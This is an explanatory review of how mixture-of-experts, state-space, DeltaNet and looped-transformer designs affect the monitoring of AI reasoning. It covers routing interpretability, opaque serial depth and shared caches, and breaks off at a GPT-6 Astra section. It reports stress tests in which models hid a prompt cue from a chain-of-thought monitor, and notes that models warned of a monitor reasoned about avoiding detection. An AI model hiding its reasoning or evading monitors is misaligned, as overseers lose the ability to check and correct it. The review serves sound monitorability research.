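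Mixture-of-experts models produce a record of routing choices that ordinary transformers do not have. Choosing eight experts out of 128 can convey about 40 bits, so 30 layers of routing can record up to 1,200 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits for the token itself. The residual stream carries information past the experts regardless of the router's choices, so this record is not an interpretable bottleneck. It could still help a monitor if people knew what the choices meant.

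At first sight, it is often possible to describe what an expert in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model does. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert had changed the residual stream most and asked it to describe the expert's function. A second model used the description to predict which of 20 new passages had activated the expert, as half of them had. Across hundreds of experts in three MoE models, most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. The functions were narrow, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX or completing the names of chemicals.

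Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found that such descriptions cover only part of what an expert does. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a latent state into simpler features, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert. They sorted features by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 features picked at random would fall into about 17 groups. In both models they studied, an expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

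They also set a harder test, in which only 15% of the passages had activated the expert. On gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, their own descriptions, which list several unrelated uses, scored 0.49 and 0.60, while those made with the method of Herbst and colleagues scored 0.38 and 0.31. Some of the drop from 0.8 occurs because fewer passages had activated the expert. Labeling every passage "active" gives an F1 of 0.67 when half of them are, but only 0.26 when 15% are. The graders in the harder test also accepted only close matches. Even so, a score of 0.49 leaves much of the routing unexplained.

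The sequence of experts that a token visits may be easier to interpret than any single expert. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, colons in clock times and colons that introduce something took visibly different paths. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that took the same path through nine middle layers tended to share a meaning across English, Chinese and Spanish. For example, "cholesterol" and "sugar" shared a path with the Spanish word for fat.

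A path of this kind identifies a token's role in its sentence, which is far less than a line of reasoning. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, compared the experts activated by 60 models' solutions to 30 competition problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to two different problems. Routing seems to have depended at least as much on writing style as on the mathematics. The researchers argue that this is expected because the router is a simple linear function of the latent state. Explaining its choices is therefore at least as hard as explaining latent states in general.

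### Does the routing record explain behaviour?

Much of the record of which experts a model selects repeats text that a monitor can already read. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a network to reconstruct text from expert choices alone, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Routing records are therefore a privacy risk, and they would help a monitor only where they contain information beyond the text.

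Router scores appear to contain information beyond the words themselves. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) had GPT-5.5 sort nearly 79,000 pieces of written reasoning from Qwen3-30B-A3B into six activities, including planning, deriving and checking. They then used a simple classifier to identify the activity from router scores. For whole pieces of reasoning, its F1 score, averaged over the activities, was 0.709, compared with 0.624 for the best classifier that used only the words or their input vectors. But the labels came from the written reasoning, so the experiment could not detect an activity that the model left out of its text.

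Other studies connect routing to the quality of the reasoning. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) found that measures based on routing tracked how sound each step was, and in 13 of 18 settings they did so better than the model's confidence in its own words. *Beyond the Trace* (2026) used routing records to reconstruct 64 readable measures of a model's reasoning state. The median correlation between the reconstructed and original measures was between 0.69 and 0.86, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

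These are correlations, and anyone monitoring a model also needs to know whether the routing causes the behaviour. The choice of experts does affect what a model writes. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that picking experts at random in Gemma 4 26B-A4B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2,436%. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng altered the scores of selected experts in four models, which shortened the models' output by a median of 30.4% and never lowered accuracy by more than half a percentage point. They attribute the shorter output mostly to models no longer rechecking answers they had already found, but it also leaves less text to monitor.

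In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) tested whether models act on the information that people can read from their routing. They collected 290 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. In each pair, one solution was correct through a certain step, and the other made its first mistake at that step. Nine MoE models had to judge whether the step was correct. For eight of them, a classifier using only the router scores would rank a correct step above an incorrect one 80% to 88% of the time.

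Du and his co-workers then copied router scores from one solution into the model's processing of another, leaving the text as it was. When they did this in all layers, the judgement shifted in all nine models. They next compared scores from a correct step with scores from a faulty step, copying each into the processing of the same text. Only one model became clearly more inclined to answer "incorrect" when the scores came from the faulty step. When they copied the residual stream at a single layer instead, eight of the nine did.

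So in most of these models the router scores reflected whether a step was correct, but that information affected the judgement mainly through the residual stream, which people cannot read directly. A monitor could use routing as a warning sign of poor reasoning that takes little compute to check, but the routing record would not explain why the model reached its answer. A normal-looking record would also be weak evidence that the unwritten reasoning was sound.

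## State-space models and other recurrence across tokens

State-space models replace some or all of the attention layers with recurrent layers. Each recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size block of numbers, called a state, and updates it at every token. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* (codepointer) explains that an attention layer has more to search as the text grows, while a recurrent layer does the same amount of work at the millionth token as at the tenth. Many recent open models are hybrids that use both kinds of layer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) describes two hybrid families: Qwen3.5, which has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and Granite 4.0, which has only four attention layers out of 40.

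The state passes unreadable information from each token to the next. The arithmetic used to update the state mostly determines whether a model can reason through a whole text without writing down any of the steps.

### How a parallel scan shortens the chain

In the simplest case the state is a single number, h. At token t the layer computes

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + b_t

where a_t sets how much of the old state to keep and b_t is the new information. In S4, an early state-space model, a is the same for every token. In Mamba, a design from 2023, both a_t and b_t depend on the current token, so the model can learn what to keep and what to drop. Neither depends on the old state, which makes the update linear.

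Eight updates take eight steps if the computer runs them in order. But two linear updates in a row always collapse into one. Suppose the state is 102 and the next two updates add 48 and divide by 5, as in the toy problem. Together they divide by 5 and add 9.6, which turns 102 into 30. In general, the update (a₁, b₁) followed by (a₂, b₂) is the same as the single update

(a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂)

and the computer can work this out before it knows the state. The parallel scan relies on this. It starts with one pair for each token. In the first round it merges each pair with the pair one place back, in the second round with the pair two places back, and in the third with the pair four places back. The table lists the tokens whose updates each pair covers.

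| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| Round 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 1–7 | 1–8 |

After three rounds, each pair covers every token from token 1 to its own position, so all eight states are available. If every a is ½, every b is 1 and the state starts at zero, the pair at position 8 goes from (½, 1) to (¼, 1.5), then (1/16, 1.875), then (1/256, 1.992). Eight separate updates give the same state, 1.992.

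Each doubling of the text adds one round, so the reference model's 131,072 tokens need 17 rounds. Each round takes one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 34 steps, compared with 17 for attention's sum over the same text.

Developers use scans and related methods in training, when they already have the whole text. When a model writes, it must update its state one token at a time, because each token has to be chosen before it can be processed. Updating the state this way does not raise the opaque serial depth, which is defined by the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Sheffield and colleagues therefore put Mamba's NLS depth only moderately above that of a comparable transformer. Scans and token-by-token updates may round numbers differently, but the definition Sheffield and colleagues use ignores such differences.

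The state also stays in its own layer, so a written token is still the only way back down the stack.

### Nonlinear recurrent networks

Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to the state at every token, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. Two such updates do not collapse into one pair, because which numbers become zero depends on the state that arrives. The scan no longer works, and each token can add to the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the bound

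O((L + T) log D)

for L layers, T tokens and a width of D. A path through the network can go up at most L times and right at most T times, so the two numbers are added together and not multiplied. For the reference model, ignoring constant factors, this comes to (60 + 131,072) × 13, or about 1.7 million. Its NLS depth as a transformer is 5,160.

The bound may be far too high for some networks. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that if the numbers in the state have limited precision, a circuit whose depth grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of tokens is enough. That depth is proportional to about 256 for a text of 64,000 tokens and 400 for a million, compared with 16 and 20 for a transformer. But the standard construction has to allow for every possible state, and a state made up of thousands of numbers has far too many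 possible values for the 10²⁶ gates that Redwood's definition permits.

Newton's method, a more practical shortcut, starts with a guess for all the states at once and corrects them through repeated linear approximations. Merrill and colleagues cite a result that this takes about (log T)² steps when the network's behaviour is predictable. The true depth of a nonlinear network may therefore depend partly on what it learned in training.

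### What a shallow state cannot track

Models that are easy to run in parallel can have difficulty tracking a series of changes. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) considers problems in which a text describes such a series and the model has to work out the result. For instance, five people each hold a coin and trade in pairs many times, and the model has to work out who ends up with Carl's coin. The order of the trades matters. The same difficulty arises in following a program's variables, or a chess game written as a list of starting and destination squares.

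Mamba multiplies each number in its state by its own factor, so a long chain of updates reduces to products of ordinary numbers, which very shallow circuits can compute. Trades move items from one place to another, and no circuit that shallow is known to track where the items are after a long series of trades. Merrill and colleagues proved that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, S4 and Mamba models with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for texts of every length. The same limit applies to transformers.

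They also trained small models on three tasks, each with 60 possible states. A one-layer nonlinear recurrent network learned all three at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, at least on the two tasks in which order matters. Transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more.

This weakness helps a monitor, because a model that cannot follow a long series of changes in its latent states has to write down the current state as it goes. But it also makes models worse at useful work, so designers have good reason to fix it. Merrill and colleagues suggested two ways to do so. One is a nonlinear update, which the scan cannot compute. The other keeps the update linear but replaces the separate factors with a full matrix that depends on the token, so that numbers in the state can mix. A one-layer model of the second kind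 learned all three tasks too, and a scan can still compute its updates.

### DeltaNet and its successors

Using a full matrix for every token takes a lot of computation, so DeltaNet uses one that takes less. DeltaNet's state is also a matrix, S, which works like a lookup table that stores values under keys. As in attention, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q for each token. It reads from S by multiplying it by q. The formulas in the table below come from *OSDN* (2026) and, for Kimi Delta Attention, from *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026).

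| Design | New state |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + v kᵀ |
| DeltaNet | S (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | α S (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | S Diag(α) (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ |

Linear attention only ever adds, so a second value stored under the same key lands on top of the first. DeltaNet removes some of the old value before it writes. A typical DeltaNet layer, as *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) sets out, first scales each key to length 1. If the table holds u under that key, the update changes it to

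(1 − β) u + β v

When β = 1, the new value replaces the old one. The gate α makes older contents fade. Gated DeltaNet has one gate for the whole table, while Kimi Delta Attention has a separate gate for each channel (each component of the key).

The range of β affects what the model can track. With β = 2 and v = 0, u becomes −u. If the sign of u flips each time someone presses a light switch, it records whether the light is on. DeltaNet cannot keep such a record over long sequences if β has to stay below 1.

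Merrill, Jiang and colleagues proved that every linear recurrent network, including DeltaNet, has a circuit only slightly deeper than a transformer's, by a factor of about 3 for long texts. They also proved that a four-layer DeltaNet can multiply a long series of 3 × 3 matrices, which is at least as hard as following the coins. In their experiments, they trained models on up to 100 matrices and tested them on up to 300. DeltaNet, a related design called RWKV-7 and a nonlinear network did well, while transformers and Mamba fell well behind. When the task was to follow a path through a graph, every model did well at the trained sizes, but only the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect on larger graphs.

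Small changes can extend this ability further. Siems and colleagues allowed the gates of Kimi Delta Attention to be negative and β to go up to 2. A negative gate reflects the state along one axis and β = 2 reflects it along another, which together make a rotation. In theory, a single layer can then solve the hardest of the three 60-state tasks on which Mamba needed ever more layers. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the modified layer ran at 96–97% of the original speed and did about as well at ordinary language modelling. The update keeps the same form, so its calculated depth should hardly change, even though the model could track more without writing anything down.

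Tracking gets much harder when the changes are uncertain. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that a state with n − 1 dimensions is enough to follow known rearrangements of n objects. If the model knows only how likely each rearrangement is, a full record needs a probability for every possible order, or 120 numbers for five objects and more than 3.6 million for ten. A plan that must allow for many possible outcomes might face a similar limit.

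### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot uses Kimi Delta Attention in Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights that it released in July 2026. According to Kimi's model card, 69 of K3's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 use full attention. In the launch post, Moonshot's product brand, Kimi (2026), says K3 makes about 2.5 times better use of computing power than its predecessor. That figure includes the effects of several design changes and of better training and data, so it doesn't show how much the recurrent layers contributed.

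Each head in K3's recurrent layers has a state of 128 × 128 numbers. If all 69 of these layers have the 96 heads listed on the model card, their states contain about 109 million numbers. The reference model's cache exceeds that size after only 111 tokens. K3's 24 attention layers also keep their own caches.

A scan over such states has to multiply matrices, and each entry of a product is a sum of 128 terms. Each round therefore takes about nine steps, compared with two for Mamba, so a straightforward scan over 131,072 tokens takes about 150 steps instead of 34. A better-designed circuit might need fewer steps.

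This explains why K3 has a much higher NLS depth per layer than standard transformers. For a standard transformer with K3's width, number of layers and text length of about a million tokens, Redwood's approximation gives a depth of 93 × 89, or 8,277. Sheffield and colleagues found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, so K3's depth is at most about twice that transformer's.

They call K3 "somewhat concerning" for monitoring, but probably less concerning than a model that reached the same depth by stacking more layers. One reason to agree is that K3's extra steps only combine linear updates, whereas an extra layer can apply a new learned, nonlinear function to the result. They also note that K3 adds little depth compared with designs that feed unreadable thoughts back in as input.

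K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to the launch post, its output may become highly unstable if the surrounding software leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns. This is evidence that the written reasoning affects what K3 does later. The post's benchmarks cover coding, knowledge work and vision, and none measures monitorability.

### Looking inside the state

Researchers can see how much weight an attention layer gave to each earlier token. A recurrent layer has no such weights, because it blends the earlier tokens into its state. If the update is linear, though, researchers can still calculate each token's share. In the example with eight tokens, where every a is ½, token 1 contributes 1/128 of its original value to the final state. *LaTIM* (2025) similarly rewrites the computation of Mamba models so that researchers can trace one token's influence on another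 with methods designed for attention.

The state may no longer contain much of the earlier text. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that a token's influence in Mamba fades exponentially with distance, and examines which information is lost. This fading is a tendency of trained models, since a layer that learned to set a to 1 could keep a number indefinitely.

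Some of what the state holds has a simple structure. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a minimal circuit for remembering which token followed which. The layer pairs each token with the one before it, stores the later token under a compressed key made from the earlier one, and sums the pairs. When the earlier token appears again, its key picks out the right pair, and the others nearly cancel out.

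Finding out which parts of a network do a given job is harder. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, looked for the heads in Mamba-2 that react strongly to boundary tokens, such as a new line. Switching off the heads their probe picked out changed the model's behaviour, which would normally be good evidence that these heads do the job. But switching off an almost entirely different set had at least as large an effect. A monitor that covered only the first set could miss the same computation elsewhere.

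Zeng and colleagues tested what recurrent layers contribute in a hybrid model. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight word pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the partner of one word. They then copied the output of three recurrent layers from that run into a run with the same list but a question about a different word. In 99 of 100 cases, the model answered the first question instead of the one in its prompt. The next attention layer also switched to the first word's entry in the list. Copying the recurrent state itself also redirected the answer.

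In this model, the recurrent layers determine which entry the model looks up, and the attention pattern shows the result. When Zeng and colleagues switched off those three recurrent layers, the attention layer's weight on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. In larger Qwen3.5 models, the selection was spread over a chain of recurrent blocks, which would make it harder to monitor at any single point. The task needs only one lookup, so the experiment doesn't show how many dependent steps of reasoning a trained model carries out in its recurrent state.

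## Looped transformers

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. The block's output vector becomes its input for the next loop, so a small set of weights can do as many steps in a row as a much deeper network. Unlike a state-space model, which passes its state from one token to the next, a looped transformer passes its state between loops while it works on a single token.

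The toy transformer had to write "150" because it ran out of layers before it could divide by 5. If it ran its four layers twice, the 150 from layer 4 would go straight back to layer 1. Layers 1 and 2 would divide it by 5, and the model could write the answer, 30, without ever writing 150. The model can still do only a limited amount of computation before writing each token, because it runs a fixed number of loops per token. As long as each loop keeps its own keys and values in the cache, a result from the last loop can return to the first only through a written token.

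### Huginn

Researchers have looped transformers since at least 2018, but most current work builds on Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion weights and only eight layers, which form three groups. The prelude (two layers) turns the text x into vectors e. The recurrent block (four layers) takes e and the current state s and produces a new state. The coda (two layers) turns the last state into probabilities p for the next token. With r loops, the computation is

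e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s_r)

With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The block receives e again in every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps and uses the data at each one. If the text entered only in the first loop, the result would depend too much on the starting state. The random s₀ also reduces this dependence, because it trains the model to reach the same result from any starting state.

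The number of loops varied at random during training, averaging 32. It was usually lower than that but occasionally much higher. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues sent error signals back through only the last eight loops. Arike (2025), in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, doubts that such training can encourage complex planning in the latent states, because the signals do not reach the loops where a plan would start. He adds that the limit may reflect the project's small budget and that a developer could raise it in later training.

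Two earlier training runs failed. In one, the state became almost identical for every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so its predictions were no better after 32 loops than after one. Changes to the rescaling steps and a lower learning rate fixed these problems.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the finished Huginn solved none with one loop and 34.8% with 32, writing out its working both times. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, Huginn solved 9.0% of the problems and the twin solved 1.8%. The gap was smaller on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, where Huginn scored 80.6% and the twin 73.2%. But Huginn passed each token through about 132 layers and the twin through eight, so the comparison doesn't show that looping is a good use of computing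 power. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights, trained on five times as much text as the finished Huginn and solved 61.9% of GSM8K.

In a comment on Arike's post, the blogger nostalgebraist asked whether loops replace written reasoning or add to it. If they add to it, a developer has no reason to make the model write less. Huginn's results suggest that they add to it. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Huginn answer GSM8K math problems without writing out any working, and it solved 3.1% with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. The loops helped far more when the model could also write. Huginn is a weak model, though, and a stronger one might solve more problems without writing.

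### Ouro and the models of 2026

ByteDance's Ouro models, from late 2025, loop the whole stack of layers instead of a middle block. The smaller one has 1.4 billion weights and 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion and 48. Both normally run four loops, so each token passes through 96 layers in the smaller model and 192 in the larger. ByteDance also released "Thinking" versions that write out long reasoning before they answer, which Huginn does not do reliably.

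Ouro receives the prompt only once, before the first loop. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls this a carry loop, because only the state carries the prompt from then on. Huginn has a re-read loop instead.

Later models have tended to use fewer loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 2026 model built for agent tasks, runs its 22 layers twice. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), subtitled "Only Loop Once for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling", explains that loops have to run one after another, so each one delays the next token, and that each loop stores its own keys and values. The reference model's cache would grow by about 2 million numbers per token with two loops and about 7.9 million with eight.

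### How much depth loops add

Looping the whole pass k times multiplies the NLS depth by k. For the reference model, two loops give 2 × 5,160 = 10,320 and eight give 41,280. A 60-layer block run twice is no deeper than an ordinary 120-layer model of the same width, which also has a depth of 120 × 86 = 10,320.

The figures for Huginn and Ouro in this table are new estimates from Redwood Research's approximation, for texts of 4,096 and 16,384 tokens.

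| Model | Layers per token | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60 | 5,160 |
| Reference model, 2 loops | 120 | 10,320 |
| Ordinary model with 120 layers | 120 | 10,320 |
| Reference model, 8 loops | 480 | 41,280 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 132 | 10,700 |
| Ouro-2.6B, 4 loops | 192 | 14,400 |
| Ouro-2.6B, 8 loops | 384 | 28,800 |

Ouro-2.6B is tiny by current standards, but with its usual four loops it comes close to 17,000, Redwood Research's upper limit for existing open reasoning models. With eight loops, it goes well past that limit.

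### When loops share a cache

All these figures apply when each loop has its own cache. Since that takes so much memory, Geiping and colleagues tested a smaller cache with room for a fixed number of loops, where later loops overwrite earlier ones. With room for 16, for example, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored. Huginn still performed well, scoring 5.86 on a conversation test with room for only four loops, compared with 5.63 for the standard setup.

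But sharing a cache between loops also lets results from later loops reach earlier loops on the next token. Suppose the reference model runs eight loops and its cache has room for four. While the model works on one token, loop 5 overwrites the entry from loop 1. The first loop on the next token then reads a result that has already been through four loops. The model can run this result through four more and store it in the same place for the token after that. Each token therefore adds 4 × 5,160 = 20,640 steps to the longest path. After 10,000 tokens, the path is about 206 million steps long, whereas with separate caches it would still be 41,280.

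None of those steps has to pass through the text. Writing dots did not help the ordinary toy model, because the 150 never entered the cache. If the toy model looped twice with a shared cache, layer 1 would store the 150 at the start of the second loop, and the next token could fetch it there. Each dot would then give the model four more layers to continue the calculation, so Sheffield and colleagues count this variant's depth as growing in proportion to the number of tokens.

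A model can only benefit from a path this long if it has learned to use it. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with separate caches and introduced sharing afterwards, so it was not trained to pass results along in this way. A developer who trained a model with a shared cache, perhaps just to save memory, could produce one that does pass results along this path, even though the number of loops per token would still be just as small.

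Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers. This resembles COCONUT, a method for continuous latent thought, and it removes the limit on depth even more directly. With this change, Huginn's predictions settled one or two loops sooner on average. Arike found this the most worrying part of the work, though he noted that Geiping and colleagues seem to have run their benchmarks without it.

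### Testing the written reasoning of looped models

The depth figures show how much reasoning a looped model could do without writing it down. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested whether extra loops make the written reasoning less informative. The study ran Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking with four, six and eight loops. Each model's weights stayed the same, so any difference between its runs had to come from the loops or from chance. The study left out two loops because the models often just repeated themselves at that setting.

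They used eight tasks. In five of them (logic, health, safety, engineering and science), the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three (general knowledge, personal preferences and legal judgments), it included a fact the model was supposed to take into account. A monitor, the language model Qwen3.8-27B, then judged whether the chain of thought mentioned this cue and relied on it.

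The score uses the same ratio as the thyroid experiment, the minimum share of correct answers that the cue must have helped produce. Wang and colleagues divided the share of correct answers that the monitor flagged by this ratio and capped the result at 100%. They ran each question four times and compared the three loop counts only on questions where the cue helped at all of them.

In ordinary use, the loops made little difference. Increasing them from four to eight changed the average score over the eight tasks from 71.0% to 68.8% for the smaller model and from 72.2% to 71.9% for the larger one. Wang and colleagues then added two stress tests. The first used a prompt with an instruction not to mention the cue. The second added a warning that a monitor would look for signs of the cue's influence. In these tests, three of the tasks showed a clear decline.

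| Task and model | Told to hide the cue: 4 / 6 / 8 loops | Warned of a monitor: 4 / 6 / 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, 1.4B | 78 / 65 / 42% | 67 / 72 / 57% |
| Logic, 2.6B | 74 / 79 / 58% | 75 / 73 / 55% |
| Science, 1.4B | 41 / 33 / 24% | 46 / 46 / 39% |
| Science, 2.6B | 52 / 56 / 44% | 67 / 68 / 48% |
| Engineering, 1.4B | 54 / 48 / 44% | 62 / 61 / 43% |
| Engineering, 2.6B | 47 / 51 / 43% | 59 / 59 / 55% |

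All twelve scores are lower with eight loops than with four, but in the larger model six loops did not consistently lower scores. Scores on the three tasks with an added fact stayed above 88% throughout. Over all eight tasks, the average under stress fell by about five or six points, but the smaller model's score on the health task rose from 39% to 59% when the prompt told the model to hide the cue.

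Wang and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The models solved about as many problems with eight loops as with four, and they did not write less. Across the 32 combinations of task, model and stress test, changes in the score did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy or length. In a logic puzzle they quote, the model mentioned the user's guess 22 times with four loops, 6 times with six loops and never with eight loops, and it gave the same answer each time. They chose this example to illustrate the pattern and do not claim to know the mechanism.

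The evidence that the reasoning moved from the text into the loops is weak. Accuracy hardly changed, so the extra loops do not seem to have let the models do more work internally. Relying on a guess that is already in the prompt also takes few reasoning steps, so these tests measure whether a model tends to mention the guess more than whether it needs to write it down. ByteDance also trained Ouro with four loops, so running it with six or eight takes it outside its training conditions. Olszowiec and colleagues measured how well the models predict the next token of a prompt after each loop. The base Ouro models did best after three or four loops and got worse after that, while the Thinking versions did best after one or two on most datasets. Part of the drop in the monitoring scores may therefore come from the extra loops making the models perform worse.

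Wang and colleagues also gave the monitor only the final answer. On the preference task, without instructions to hide the cue, the smaller model's score fell from 46% with four loops to 3% with eight. In the examples they show, the answer had shrunk to a single letter, while the reasoning before it still discussed the user's preference.

The other part of the study compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which always runs two loops, with six ordinary models. Two had a similar number of weights, two had a similar number of layers, and two had about as many layers as Nanbeige runs across both loops.

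| Condition | Nanbeige4.2-3B | Six ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 81% | 66–77% |
| Told to hide the cue | 79% | 66–79% |
| Warned of a monitor | 95% | 79–93% |

Wang and colleagues call this comparison noisy because the models also differ in training data, later training, type of attention and ability. They conclude only that it gives no evidence that looping alone makes a model harder to monitor. Nanbeige is also a mild case of looping, since it uses 44 layers per token, fewer than many ordinary models. The warning about a monitor raised the average score of all seven models, apparently because they discussed in their reasoning how to avoid being caught.

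They also tried Huginn but left it out of the main results because it rarely used the cue and didn't reliably follow instructions to hide it.

### Reading the state between loops

A monitor can use a looped model's own output layers to turn its state into words after each loop, because every loop ends at the same point in the network as the final one. In an ordinary transformer, the logit lens has to apply the output layers to states from middle layers, which were not trained to feed them directly.

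Olszowiec and colleagues read out eight looped models in this way. In six of them, including all four Ouro models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer were settled after the first loop, meaning that the most likely token never changed again. The later loops mostly made the model more confident in that token. Huginn had settled only 33% of its tokens after one loop and needed 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90%. The most likely token changed about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones.

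A monitor could therefore save effort by concentrating on the minority of tokens that changed between loops. But it would be reading the model's current guess at the next word, which need not include the reasoning behind it. The readout is not an interpretable bottleneck, because the whole state (2,048 numbers in Ouro and 5,280 in Huginn) goes on to the next loop whatever the readout shows.

Lu and colleagues looked directly for intermediate steps in Huginn's computation. They gave the model small sums such as 2 × 3 + 1, told it to answer immediately, and tracked the tokens for the intermediate result, 6, and the answer, 7, through 16 loops. If the model worked step by step, 6 should have become likely before 7. Instead, both became likely within the first few loops, in no clear order, although their ranks often switched around the sixth loop.

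The results also depended on the method. At the last layer of the block, the logit lens gave words like "unity" and "friendships", but passing the same state through the coda first gave digits. At the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda gave words such as "clarification". Huginn got only 19% of these sums right, so there may have been little step-by-step reasoning to find. Lu and colleagues do not rule out that such reasoning exists in a form their tools miss.

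Geiping and colleagues plotted how the model's state changed from loop to loop. For many tokens, it settled at a fixed point. For others, such as the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, it followed something like an orbit. They suggest that the model uses these orbits for arithmetic, but nobody can yet translate one into a step of reasoning.

A clear readout doesn't prove that the model uses the information it shows. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) makes this point about the logit lens and pairs its readings with experiments that change the state and check whether the output changes. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima shows how readings can mislead. She trained a very small looped model on a task whose input leaked information about the reward, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the state after every loop. The probes scored perfectly at every depth, but probes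 on the input alone, before any loop had run, did too. The perfect scores were therefore not evidence of what the loops were doing.

### More layers, or a dial

One view is that looping is only a way to add layers without adding weights, and at equal depth this seems right. A model that runs 60 layers twice can't carry out a longer chain of steps between tokens than one that runs 120 layers once, and it has about half as many weights in which to store shortcuts. The readouts between loops also give a monitor a little more information, though they are limited. Someone who accepts an ordinary 120-layer model therefore has no obvious reason to object to the looped one.

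To make an ordinary model deeper, a developer has to add layers and train their weights. A looped model's depth can be adjusted by changing the number of loops, using the weights it already has. Geiping and colleagues report their best GSM8K result, 47.2%, from running Huginn with 64 loops, twice its training average. Eight loops would add about as much depth as a decade of ordinary growth at the rate Sheffield and colleagues estimate.

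So far, looped models have benefited from only a limited number of loops. Without written reasoning, Huginn gained nothing on GSM8K beyond 32 loops, and Ouro's performance on text declines beyond four. But these limits come partly from training. Ouro always ran four loops in training, while Huginn trained with a wide range of loop counts and tolerates more. A developer who wanted 16 useful loops would train the model for them.

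Computing requirements are probably the stronger limit on looping at the moment. Every loop takes time and computing power that could go into a larger model or more written tokens, and the drop from 32 loops in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Nanbeige suggests that developers have found those uses better. But all of these models have fewer than 4 billion weights, and the balance may be different for much larger ones. It would also shift if shared caches removed most of the added memory use, and that change would lengthen the unwritten path most.

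To judge a looped model, an outsider would need to know how many layers each loop contains, how many loops the developer used in training, and whether the loops share a cache, as well as the number of loops per token. These details became a public concern in September 2026, after press reports that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer.

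## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over what made it harder to monitor

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's published measurements show that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many safety researchers suspected that the architecture was the cause, because a press report two days before the announcement had described Astra as a looped transformer. OpenAI has mostly pointed to other causes, such as better pretraining and changes in how models learn to reason.

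### The report and OpenAI's reply

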